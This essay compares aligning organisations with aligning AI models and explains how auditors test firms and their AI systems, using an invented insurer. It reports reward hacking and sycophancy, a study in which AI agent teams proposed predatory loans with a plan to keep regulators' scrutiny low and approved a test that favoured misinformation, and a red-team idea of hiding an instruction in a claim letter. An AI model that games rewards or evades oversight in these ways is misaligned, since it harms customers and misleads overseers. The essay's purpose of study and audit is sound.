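In most organisations nobody sets out to defraud anyone, and economists trace many ordinary failures to the principal-agent problem. It arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent, here a person and not software) who has different interests and usually knows more about the work. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) calls the resulting losses agency costs, which include what the principal spends on supervision, what the agent spends to show they can be trusted, and whatever the principal still loses. The paper opens with Adam Smith's complaint of 1776 that negligence and waste will always prevail, more or less, among people who manage a company for others.

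The insurer contains a chain of these relationships, from shareholders to managers to the head of claims to the reviewers. The claimant isn't a principal anywhere in the chain, so they might still lose out even if the reviewers did exactly what the shareholders wanted.

Principals try to steer agents with rewards, and they often reward the wrong thing. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, observes that people find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. One of Kerr's examples is an insurance firm that wanted accurate payments but judged its claims staff partly by complaints and returned cheques. Underpaid customers complained and overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, so the staff learned to pay when in doubt. The invented insurer has the opposite problem, because it hopes for careful review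 but rewards 120 finished files a day. Talking About Organizations' *Reward Systems*, a podcast episode about the article, notes that some of Kerr's examples were peculiar to 1975 but calls the pattern too common to ignore.

Developers face a similar problem when they train a model. They can't directly reward "a good answer", so they reward something they can measure, such as the approval of the people who rate the answers. The model may then learn to win approval by flattery. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Edelman and colleagues count sycophancy as one form of it.

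The organisation is easier to correct than the model in two respects. Training changes the network itself, so a model that has learned to flatter will do so with every customer who buys it, whereas the quota changes only what the reviewers do while it lasts. Most of them could start reading files the day after the manager abolished it. The reviewers also know that they are approving files unread and could tell an auditor so, while a model's account of its own motives may be unreliable. But a developer generally wants to discover that its model is gaming the score, because the product suffers, while the insurer saves wages as long as nobody looks into the reviews.

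Some apparent follies are also deliberate. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do it. The insurer needs both speed and care, so it might pay for speed, which is easy to count, and rely on professional pride for care. A mismatch between a firm's rewards and its stated aims is therefore a reason to check the records of what reviewers did to see whether the arrangement works. The insurer's reviewers spent four minutes on each file, which is too little time for a careful review.

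The two kinds of gaming can also reinforce each other. If the insurer counts every approved recommendation as correct, the system will look almost perfect because hurried reviewers approve without reading. If the insurer then adjusts the system to win more approvals, it is tuning the system to those reviewers' habits.

### When every member of the team is aligned

It is hard to test on real firms whether well-behaved members make a well-behaved organisation, because no two employees are alike and nobody can rerun a company with one change. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents, giving the same task to a single agent and to a team whose members all ran on the same model. The team members had different roles, communicated and worked towards a common goal.

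In ten of the 12 tasks, the agents worked for a fictional consultancy on a client's business problem. Each problem was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so the profitable answer was known to tempt real firms. In one, a regional bank wants to earn more from its loans. The team consisted of managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another and produced a proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate the discussion before writing.

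In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One was a program that recommends 50 news articles, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other was a treatment policy for intensive-care patients, some of whom had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a cheap policy risked missing cases. A project manager divided the work among coding agents, which had to approve one another's code.

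Shen and colleagues scored each result for business value and for ethics. For the consultancy, an AI grader judged business value on a rubric from case competitions and ethics on eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. For the software, they ran the programs and measured views against the share of false articles, and cost per patient against the share of missed sepsis cases. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. "Ethics" here means only adherence to a developer's published standard or avoidance of one specific harm.

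With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. The difference was large on the bank task. In a shorter account of the work, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers, calling it predatory lending, and proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in poor postal districts and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. It also included a plan for keeping regulators' scrutiny low.

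Refusals explain only part of the difference in ethics scores. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns full marks for ethics. Across the consultancy tasks, the single agents led by 2.92 points on the original seven-point ethics scale, and by 2.27 after the researchers removed every refusal. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also scored the single agents higher in a sample of 74. They gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38, while the AI grader gave 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were crowdworkers rather than specialists in ethics.

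The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager splits up a task, an agent that only has to forecast revenue doesn't consider whom the loans will hurt, and a limit is lost if nobody copies it into the smaller task. Second, objections didn't spread. Agents who raised ethical concerns by email got no reply, and their colleagues then left them off later messages. In one software run, an agent devised a test that favoured misinformation and sent it for approval to a colleague who had written a more balanced program, and the colleague approved it without comment. The researchers added simple review steps, but these did not close the gap.

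The ethics gap between single agents and teams varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap. With Claude Opus 4.5, whose developer had tested it specifically for safety as an agent, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task, single agents and teams using Opus 4.5 both became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its teams ineffective.

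Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat and some random. The main influence on ethics was the share of agents instructed to ignore it. Team structure mattered less, though hierarchies and hub-and-spoke teams, in which messages pass through a central agent, did slightly worse on both scores.

The experiment shows that an organisation made up of aligned agents can still be misaligned. It shows this more cleanly than a study of a real company could, because the model is the same on both sides of the comparison. It does not show how often this happens in firms staffed by people. The agents had no wages to protect, no friendships at work and no memory of past scandals, any of which could make a human team behave worse or better. The tasks also forced a choice between profit and ethics, which many real tasks don't. Shen and colleagues note that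 information barriers and conflicting local incentives are familiar causes of trouble in human organisations, and the insurer could easily have an approver who trusts that someone else has checked. If the insurer replaced its claims department with a team of agents, the findings would apply to it much more directly. It would still have to test its own team, since the gap nearly vanished on some tasks with a newer model.

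### Is an institution harder to align than an AI?

The comparison between aligning an organisation and aligning a model is easy to get wrong, as an exchange on an internet forum shows. In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Douglas (2025) proposed using AI to help societies reason and coordinate. One difficulty Douglas mentioned was that people are "less than perfect" at overseeing institutions and making them corrigible (open to correction).

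A commenter took this to mean that institutions are harder to align than AI and objected. The commenter agreed that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is certainly harder to oversee than the chatbot Claude 4, but argued that the fair comparison is with an AI that has the Federal Reserve's abilities and powers, such as the power to set interest rates. The bank's goal is maximum employment and stable prices, which it mostly pursues within legal and ethical bounds. If someone built an AI that did the same job and behaved as well, the commenter wrote, people would say the builder had solved alignment.

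Douglas had not claimed that institutions were harder to align, so the commenter withdrew the objection but kept the argument. The commenter still thought that institutions might prove harder for other reasons. Researchers can partly read a network's inner workings but not an employee's brain, and they can't copy an institution to test it. Institutions also have no counterpart to gradient descent, which improves a network by adjusting its numbers in many small steps. Powerful institutions already exist, whereas developers can still shape an AI before it has power. However, people have less experience with AI than with institutions.

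The commenter is right to hold power constant, but the Federal Reserve is a favourable example because its goals are public and anyone can look up the inflation rate. The insurer trades off cost against care through internal targets that its customers never see. The central bank probably also behaves well partly because its staff can argue, stall or resign. An organisation that hands its staff's work to AI loses some of that resistance. In Shen and colleagues' teams, the agents that objected had little influence on the rest.

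Douglas said that replacing a badly aligned institution with an aligned AI would partly work, but somebody would still have to decide what the AI is aligned with. If it is aligned with an institution, the original problem returns. For example, an insurer that bought a perfectly obedient model would still have to decide when to pay claims. Aligning the AI with some combination of everyone's preferences is a different hard problem.

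### Aligning both together

Edelman and colleagues propose aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time, which they call full-stack alignment. The "stack" is the series of levels between a person and the wider economy, and their main worry is that values become distorted as they pass up through these levels. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection with other people becomes engagement in the recommendation software, daily active users at the company, and quarterly revenue in the market. At the insurer, a customer's wish for security might become "claims closed per day" and then "cost per claim". The distortion is hard to correct because people struggle to express goals they share, such as an education that produces well-rounded citizens rather than high test scores, and because laws change much more slowly than technology.

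Edelman and colleagues blame part of this on how institutions and developers represent values. A ranking of preferences records what somebody chose but not why, so compulsive scrolling looks the same as enjoyment. Principles written in plain text, such as "be helpful", are often as vague as corporate mission statements and can mean almost anything in a difficult case. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which record reasons and social context and separate lasting values from passing impulses. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a difficult decision and asks what they would pay attention to when making it. When the question was how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, the aim was to get past slogans to considerations such as kindness and support.

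For the insurer, such interviews might reveal that claimants care most about a quick, honest explanation, which no current target measures. An auditor could already borrow the idea of tracing a stated purpose through the firm's targets and noting where the targets stop reflecting it. But the programme is at an early stage as a way to align firms, and Edelman and colleagues describe it as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Better descriptions of value would help managers who have misunderstood their customers, but they would do much less at a firm whose managers understand what claimants want and earn more by not providing it.

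## Which tests made for models can be run on a firm?

Economists, bank supervisors and security testers already test how organisations behave without copying them, though their tests cost more than tests of models and usually provide weaker evidence. The forum commenter who compared the Federal Reserve with a chatbot was mostly right that nobody can copy an institution, but went too far in concluding that nobody can run evaluations on one.

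Evaluators can run many copies of a model at once, so a test with thousands of questions may take minutes. They can reset the model after each question so that one answer doesn't influence the next. They can also change a single word in a question, run both versions many times, and attribute any consistent difference in the answers to that word. They can't do any of this with a firm. An insurer, for example, has one claims department, whose staff remember earlier inspections, get tired, and never handle the same claim twice under the same conditions.

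Each of the main methods for testing models still has a rough counterpart for firms.

| Method for a model | Closest method for a firm | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Emergency drill or bank stress test | Repetition, and in a stress test any sight of how people behave |
| Propensity evaluation | Correspondence test or mystery shopping | Precision about any one firm |
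| Red-teaming | Authorised attack on a working firm | The chance to start again, and the freedom to try anything |
| Interpretability (the study of a network's inner workings) | Records and interviews | The ability to change one internal part and rerun the whole |

### Drills and stress tests

For a firm, the closest equivalent of a capability evaluation is an emergency drill. The insurer could switch off its claims system one morning to see whether the reviewers still remember how to assess claims by hand, which an auditor can't learn from a written emergency plan. But the drill is a single trial with whoever came to work that day, and the staff learn from it, so a repeat would test a slightly different department. If the managers announce the date, people will prepare. That is acceptable in a test of what the firm can do at its best, but the auditor would learn little about how the firm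 would cope on an ordinary day.

Some emergencies, such as recessions, are too harmful to stage, so bank supervisors calculate how banks would fare in them. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks against a hypothetical recession with unemployment at 10 per cent, house prices down 30 per cent and share prices down 58 per cent. It estimated that the banks would lose nearly $708 billion in total. Their main capital ratio, which compares their own funds with their risk-weighted assets, would fall from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent. The regulatory minimum is 4.5 per cent, and the Federal Reserve reported that all 32 banks would stay above their minimums.

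The calculation in a bank stress test can be rerun with different inputs, unlike a drill. But it tests a mathematical description of the bank, so its results are reliable only if that description is accurate. For example, the Federal Reserve's models project higher interest income during the recession for banks that have recently earned more of it, which may not hold in a real crisis. The models were open for public comment in 2026, and the Federal Reserve left capital requirements unchanged until it could run the test with revised models. The test also uses fixed assumptions about payments such as dividends, so it doesn't show what managers would decide under pressure.

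An auditor could do a similar calculation for the insurer. Forty reviewers who spend fifteen minutes on each file can read 1,280 files in an eight-hour day. If a storm brings in 3,000 claims a day, either the queue grows by 1,720 claims a day or the time for each file falls to 6.4 minutes. The calculation takes little effort and doesn't disrupt anyone's work, but the auditor can't tell from it whether managers would let the queue grow or tell the reviewers to hurry.

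### Sending a firm matched requests

Evaluators often measure a model's propensities by changing one feature of a question and comparing the answers. Mystery shoppers test a firm in a similar way, by posing as customers and recording how it treats them. But shoppers differ in manner and appearance, so if one gets worse service than another, the reason is hard to identify. Correspondence tests avoid much of this problem. In these field experiments, researchers send an organisation matched fictitious requests, usually in writing, that differ in one feature.

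The best behavioural test of firms so far is probably a correspondence test of hiring. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) studied how much companies differ in their treatment of Black and white applicants. Earlier researchers had mostly answered whatever job advertisements they found, which reveals little about any one employer. Kline and colleagues applied repeatedly to the same 108 companies, drawn from the Fortune 500 list of the largest American firms and their subsidiaries. They aimed to find 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, all in different counties.

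Most vacancies received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart. In each pair, the researchers randomly gave one applicant a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They also assigned schools, previous jobs and other details at random, so the applications in a pair differed in more than the name, but these other differences averaged out across thousands of pairs. The researchers sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 vacancies and counted how often the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

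Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. After adjusting for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 per cent of the rate for Black applicants. Earlier American experiments had typically found larger proportional gaps. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may discriminate less, and note that employers contacted their applicants unusually often.

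The racial gap in contact rates varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gap itself. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Because men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, a regulator who looked only at the average would have concluded that large employers treat the sexes alike.

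There is good evidence that these tendencies belong to the firms rather than to a few prejudiced recruiters. The racial gaps at each company persisted over time and across states. Kline and colleagues also calculated that, at the companies most clearly discriminating, discrimination affected at least 20 per cent of vacancies, and the true share may be much higher.

Of the 108 firms, 83 used an outside company's platform to receive applications, and these platforms often offer automated screening. If the software had caused the discrimination, firms on the same platform should have had similar gaps, but the choice of platform accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between firms. (The paper prints 0.1 per cent, which appears to be an error because its own standard deviations give about 10 per cent.) The experiment took place between 2019 and 2021, before firms could use today's language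 models to screen applicants, so the share may be different now. The experiment still shows how a behavioural test of firms can separate the influence of a purchased system from that of its buyer.

### What the experiment can tell about one firm

Even with a thousand applications to one company, the result for each company was noisy. One firm in the insurance and real estate group had a measured gap of 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the data fit roughly anything from almost no gap to one of 5.5 points. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many applications, and a recruiter might well notice 4,000 fictitious applicants.

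Kline and colleagues reduced the noise by combining each firm's result with the pattern across all firms. Extreme results are more likely than moderate ones to be partly due to chance, so the method pulls them towards the average. For the firm just described, the best estimate fell from 2.8 points to 1.8. The researchers also listed the firms they could call discriminatory while keeping the expected share of false accusations at or below 5 per cent. The list had 23 firms, about one of which was probably there by mistake. These 23 accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the contacts lost to racial discrimination.

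Ranking the firms is harder still. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) set the penalty for putting two firms in the wrong order at four times the reward for putting them in the right order. A pair is then worth ranking only if confidence in the order exceeds 80 per cent, since at 80 per cent the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). This rule sorted 97 employers into just four grades. The five firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants an estimated 22 per cent more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade had very small gaps.

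A firm's grade depends partly on the average for its industry, which is a weakness when judging a single firm. Without the industry averages, the same data supported only three grades. Car dealers did badly as a group, so a fair-minded dealer could get a worse grade than its own conduct deserves. That risk is reasonable when a regulator is choosing whom to investigate, one of the uses *Audits as Evidence* (2019) proposes for such estimates, but the grade would be a poor basis for a fine. Kline and colleagues say it is unclear whether evidence from a correspondence test could win a discrimination case on its own.

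The method also covers only what an outsider can see. Kline and colleagues tested entry-level jobs and measured only employers' first contact with applicants, so they couldn't detect bias in interviews or promotions. A tester who sent the insurer matched questions about cover could measure how politely and quickly it replies, but not how it decides real claims.

### How many trials are enough?

Many tests of models and firms look for failures rather than differences. Suppose an auditor slips n wrong recommendations into the reviewers' queue and the reviewers catch every one. Their true miss rate may still be above zero. If they miss a proportion p of wrong recommendations, the chance that they catch all n in independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher, they would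 catch all n less than 5 per cent of the time.

If 25 trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 11.3 per cent. The bound falls to 4.9 per cent for 60 trials and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of trials, gives 12, 5 and 0.1 per cent. An evaluator can easily run 3,000 trials on a model, but even 60 may be difficult for a claims department. The same limit applies to tests of internal controls, the checks a firm uses to catch its own failures.

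The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, but decisions within a firm seldom are. Reviewers in one team share a manager, a training course and probably some poor habits, so the tenth decision from a team adds less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions from each team and ρ is the correlation between decisions within a team.

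If an auditor samples 50 decisions from each of 20 teams, and decisions within a team have a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,000 decisions are equivalent to only about 169 independent ones. If the auditor finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1.8 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Collecting more decisions from the same teams helps little, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 200 independent ones (20 divided by 0.1). Sampling five decisions from each of 200 teams would be much better, equivalent to about 714 independent decisions. Kline and colleagues spread their applications over different counties partly to avoid sending several to the same manager.

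Tests of models can have the same problem. An evaluator who runs one claim file through the system 3,000 times learns a lot about how it handles that file but almost nothing about how it handles other claims. To support a bound of 0.1 per cent on the system's failure rate in real work, the 3,000 files would have to be different and drawn at random from the kind of claims the insurer receives.

### Attacking a working firm

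Red-teaming carries over to firms more directly than the other methods, because security testers were attacking organisations with permission before anyone applied the term to language models. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), first published in 2018, describes a demanding version for financial firms, including insurers. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. The testers attack the systems a firm is using, along with the people and procedures around them.

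Preparation takes up to six months. The firm chooses the critical functions to test, such as paying claims, and sets targets known as flags. At the insurer, a flag might be reading a customer's medical file or changing a payment. Only a small control team knows about the exercise, which is kept secret from the staff who defend the firm's systems. An outside intelligence company then studies the firm as a criminal would, looking for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and careless social media posts by employees. It writes at least three attack scenarios, which together must include interrupted service, corrupted data and leaked confidential information.

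The attackers then have at least 12 weeks. They may send deceptive emails, telephone staff under false pretences or, with the firm's formal consent, try to enter the building. If they get stuck, the control team can help, for example by giving them access to the internal network, and must record any help it gives. Afterwards the defenders learn what happened, write their own account and go through the attack step by step with the attackers.

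Such tests are compulsory for banks classed as significant. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) explains how banks can use the TIBER-EU framework to comply. Criteria in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) determine whether an insurer must do the same.

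Testers who red-team a firm have far less freedom than those who red-team a model. They can't restore the firm to its starting state after a mistake, and they lose much of the surprise if an employee recognises the attack. They also have to avoid real damage, since a crash could stop genuine payments. Criminals face none of these limits and may prepare for months, which is why the ECB allows the control team to help the testers. But this help changes what the result means. If the testers reach the medical files after receiving a password, the firm learns what a thief with a password could do, but not how likely a thief is to get one. For this reason, the ECB's framework has no pass or fail.

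This kind of exercise tests whether a firm can protect itself, so an insurer that refuses valid claims could do very well in it. An auditor could still use the procedure for other purposes. For example, the testers might hide an instruction to the model in a claimant's letter and see whether the claim goes through, whether a reviewer notices, and what the reviewer's manager does about it.

### Records instead of inner workings

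Behavioural tests show what a firm tends to do but often don't show why. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that contacted applicants from fewer telephone numbers. Using fewer numbers suggests that a central office handled recruitment. The researchers suspect that personnel practices matter, but their experiment couldn't establish how. To find out, someone would have to read the hiring rules and talk to the recruiters.

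Interpretability researchers look inside a model's network for the parts that produce a behaviour, and can then alter a part and run the model again to check whether the behaviour changes. An auditor can't rerun an insurer's last year without its head of claims. The nearest substitute is to study a change that the firm made anyway. If the insurer doubled its reviewers' quota in May, the auditor can compare how many recommendations they rejected in April with how many they rejected in June. This comparison is weaker than an experiment on a network, because the mix of claims may also have changed.

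In other ways, a firm is easier to understand than a neural network. Its records are in ordinary language, so an email that sets a quota of 120 claims a day needs little interpretation. Employees can explain why they ignored a rule, and an auditor can check one person's account against another's. But people write records and answer questions with an audience in mind, and may conceal what matters most.

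### The part of a firm that can now be copied

The objection that a firm can't be copied for testing is weaker when the firm uses AI. An insurer can't copy the judgement of an employee who assesses claims alone. But once a model recommends whether to pay each claim, the insurer can copy the configured system and run it without affecting real claims, which makes that part of the firm's decision-making as easy to test as a model.

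For example, an auditor could take 3,000 old claims, copy each one with only the surname changed, and compare the recommendations. Suppose the new surname turns 80 payments into refusals and 10 refusals into payments. The system then refuses 70 more claims, or 2.3 per cent of the total, solely because of the name. This is a correspondence test like the one on employers, but it needs no fictitious customers, deceives nobody and could be finished in a day. The auditor could repeat it whenever someone edits the instructions.

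Configuration drift is a danger here too, so the copy needs the same model version and settings as the system in use. The auditor may also need the developer's permission to run so many tests, and someone has to protect the medical details in real claims.

The copy does not include the staff or their incentives, so the auditor also needs a smaller test of the reviewers at work, and can combine the two results. Suppose the copy gets 5 per cent of claims wrong, or 500 in 10,000. The auditor then places 60 claims with wrong recommendations in the real queue, one for each of 60 reviewers in separate teams, and the reviewers catch them all. The upper bound on their miss rate is 4.9 per cent, so no more than about 25 of the 500 errors should reach customers. This holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

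If the insurer has only six teams and plants ten claims in each, a correlation of 0.1 within each team makes the 60 trials equivalent to about 32 independent ones. The bound then rises to roughly 9 per cent, or 45 errors. Running the copied system another million times would not lower the bound, because the uncertainty comes from the reviewers.

If AI agents take over more of the staff's work, an auditor will be able to copy more of the firm. Shen and colleagues could compare 90 simulated consultancies only because every employee was a program. In a claims department staffed entirely by agents, the auditor could copy the reviewers too and test the effect of doubling their quota, but the test would still exclude the people who set the quota and profit from it.

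### Testing people without telling them

Behavioural tests of a firm usually work best when the staff don't know about them, but they can inconvenience recruiters in a way that tests can't inconvenience a copied model. In the hiring experiment, employers tried to contact roughly 20,000 applicants who didn't exist. Each message took little time, but nobody at the firms had agreed to take part, and a real applicant may occasionally have waited longer as a result. The defence is that discrimination is illegal, harms people who can seldom prove it, and would probably stop during an announced test. Kline and colleagues also withheld the firms' names when they published the results in 2022, though they later planned to release the names after peer review.

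Researchers still use the method. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports another large résumé experiment, and it cites an alternative that Kessler, Low and Sullivan developed in 2019 to avoid deception. In that alternative, employers rate résumés they know are invented, and they have a reason to answer honestly because the researchers use the ratings to match them with real candidates. This solves the problem of consent, but it only reaches employers who volunteer, and they know that someone is studying their choices.

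In a TIBER-EU exercise, the firm consents on behalf of employees who know nothing about it. The framework therefore requires the testers' contracts to forbid them to threaten, bribe or blackmail anyone. Their plan must set ethical boundaries for deceiving staff and protect the privacy of the people involved, and the control team can stop the exercise at any time. After the preparation and 12 weeks of attacks, the reports and follow-up can take another 18 weeks. The ECB gives cost as a reason for not expecting a test more than about once every three years, and a firm can replace its model and most of its claims staff in that interval.

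The auditor of the insurer would need similar safeguards. An outsider who submits invented claims may be committing fraud, so the insurer or a regulator would have to authorise the test. Someone would have to remove the planted claims before they were paid and make sure they didn't delay payments to real customers. The reviewers deserve protection too. If the auditor gives managers the names of those who missed planted errors, the managers may discipline them for working at the speed needed to meet the quota. Reporting the results by team, alongside the time each team had per file, would make that less likely.

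## How would an auditor check a firm's control over the AI it uses?

An auditor who plants 60 wrong recommendations among the insurer's claims learns only how the reviewers handled those 60. The insurer needs to catch its own mistakes during the rest of the year, when no auditor is watching. Financial auditors have worked on this problem for decades by testing a firm's internal controls, which include rules, checks and the division of duties. Much of their method also works for AI.

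### How auditors test a control

Suppose the insurer requires a second manager to approve any payment above £10,000. An auditor first checks the control's design, asking whether it would work if everyone followed it. It might not, because an employee could split a £12,000 payment into two of £6,000 and avoid the second approval. If the insurer closes that gap, the auditor checks the control's operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked in practice over a period. Even a well-designed control fails if the second manager approves every payment without reading it or has lent a colleague the password. Under AS 2201, the US standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting, the auditor also considers whether the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do so.

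Auditors have four main ways of gathering evidence about a control. AS 2201 ranks them by the strength of the evidence they usually produce, from asking questions (weakest) to redoing the work (strongest).

| Method | What the auditor does about the £10,000 rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks managers how they approve large payments | People may describe the rule rather than what they do |
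| Observing | Watches a manager approve several payments | People take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspecting records | Picks large payments from the whole year and looks for the second approval | An approval on file doesn't prove that anyone read the claim |
| Redoing the work | Reads the same claims and decides independently whether to approve them | It is slow, and the auditor has to know how to assess claims |

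Under the standard, auditors can never rely on asking questions alone. Records can also be weak evidence, which is especially important for AI because a system that logs a click for every approved recommendation will show a complete set of approvals whether or not anyone read the files.

Controls that software performs by itself, such as blocking every large payment that lacks a second approval, need less testing because they work the same way all year. AS 2201 therefore lets an auditor test such a control once and rely on the result in later years, provided the program has not changed and the firm restricts who can change it. A language model doesn't fit this rule well, because it may treat two nearly identical claims differently and its developer can alter it without the insurer's knowledge. An auditor should test a sample of the model's recommendations from the whole period, much as they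 would test an employee's decisions. They can still apply the AS 2201 rule to the simpler software around the model, such as a filter that stops letters containing bank details.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Outside auditors visit for a few weeks, so large firms also employ their own. The Institute of Internal Auditors divides the work in its three lines model. The first line does the work and manages its risks, which at the insurer is the job of the claims department. The second line is made up of risk and compliance specialists, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. Internal audit, the third line, examines the other two and reports to the board, so the managers it examines can't easily suppress its findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces internal audit to the 1930s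 and calls it standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

The insurer could fill all three lines and still miss its problem with the reviewers. The head of claims may treat the quota as a staffing matter, while the risk team tests only the software. An internal auditor can examine the quota and the software together.

Internal auditors know the firm well, but outsiders may suspect them of "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues put it. A firm can also outsource the whole audit function, or keep its own head of audit and bring in outside specialists. The British bank Monzo's audit function was fully outsourced in 2018 and largely in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues think combining an in-house head with outside specialists offers AI developers the best balance. This would probably also suit the insurer, whose auditors understand claims but may never have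 tested a language model.

They also compare three levels at which internal auditors of an AI developer could work. A model-level audit examines a model's abilities and safeguards directly. It gives the strongest evidence about dangerous abilities, but it is expensive, can delay releases and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. A system-level audit covers access, logging, monitoring and incident response in live use. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills it requires, and its findings stay current for longer. It can show whether the firm would notice someone getting past the model's safeguards, but not how often people succeed.

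A governance-level audit examines who makes which decisions and with what information. It relies mainly on interviews and documents, which makes it the cheapest of the three but also the easiest to pass with paperwork alone. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. It had risk registers and written procedures for incidents, but it didn't fix known weaknesses in its software, and attackers used them in a major data breach in 2017.

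Gomez and colleagues rate the cost and durability of each level as high, medium or low, based on argument rather than measurement. They consider governance the most stable level because boards and decision rights seldom change. That seems too optimistic for a deployer, since staffing targets are also part of governance and can change overnight. They say firms usually audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years. They also describe unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. A new quota for the insurer's reviewers would be a good reason to start one.

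### How banks check the models they use

The closest precedent for auditing a user of AI comes from banking. Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of using such models. In the guidance, "model" means any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as a formula for the chance that a borrower will default.

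The regulators were concerned about banks misusing models as well as about errors in the models themselves. For example, a formula that accurately predicts defaults among homeowners can be wrong when a bank applies it to students. The regulators therefore expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models, including those under development or recently retired, and to review each one at least once a year.

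Banks also had to have their models validated by people with a degree of independence from those who built and used them. Validators examine whether the theory and data make sense, monitor the model as conditions change, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2 per cent of a group of loans would default and 4 per cent did, the validator has to find out why.

The best-known idea in the guidance is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's faults and get them corrected. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. At the insurer, a junior analyst might notice that the instruction on missing receipts contradicts the policy. If the analyst reports to the head of claims, who wrote the instruction, the analyst may be competent but is not in a position to challenge it effectively.

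SR 11-7 also covered models that banks bought. It told banks to ask the seller for evidence of how it had developed and tested the model, to check the model's results on their own business, and to plan for the seller withdrawing it. A bank could buy a model without seeing its code, but it remained responsible for how it used the model.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge and the validation of bought models, but is looser. The agencies describe a model inventory as common industry practice, set no fixed interval for reviews, and judge validation by its rigour rather than by where the validators sit in the organisation. They also say that supervisors will not criticise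 a bank just for ignoring the guidance, although the bank may still face action for unsafe practices or breaking the law.

The new guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, explains that these technologies are new and changing fast, and that the regulators planned to ask for public comment on how banks use them. If the insurer were a bank, the guidance would cover an older scoring formula but not its claims system.

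The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The agency uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence. Examiners are to look at what a system may do, what would happen if it failed, who supervises it and what evidence shows that its controls keep working. The OCC suggests judging risk by consequences rather than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards for banks, though it shows what examiners may ask.

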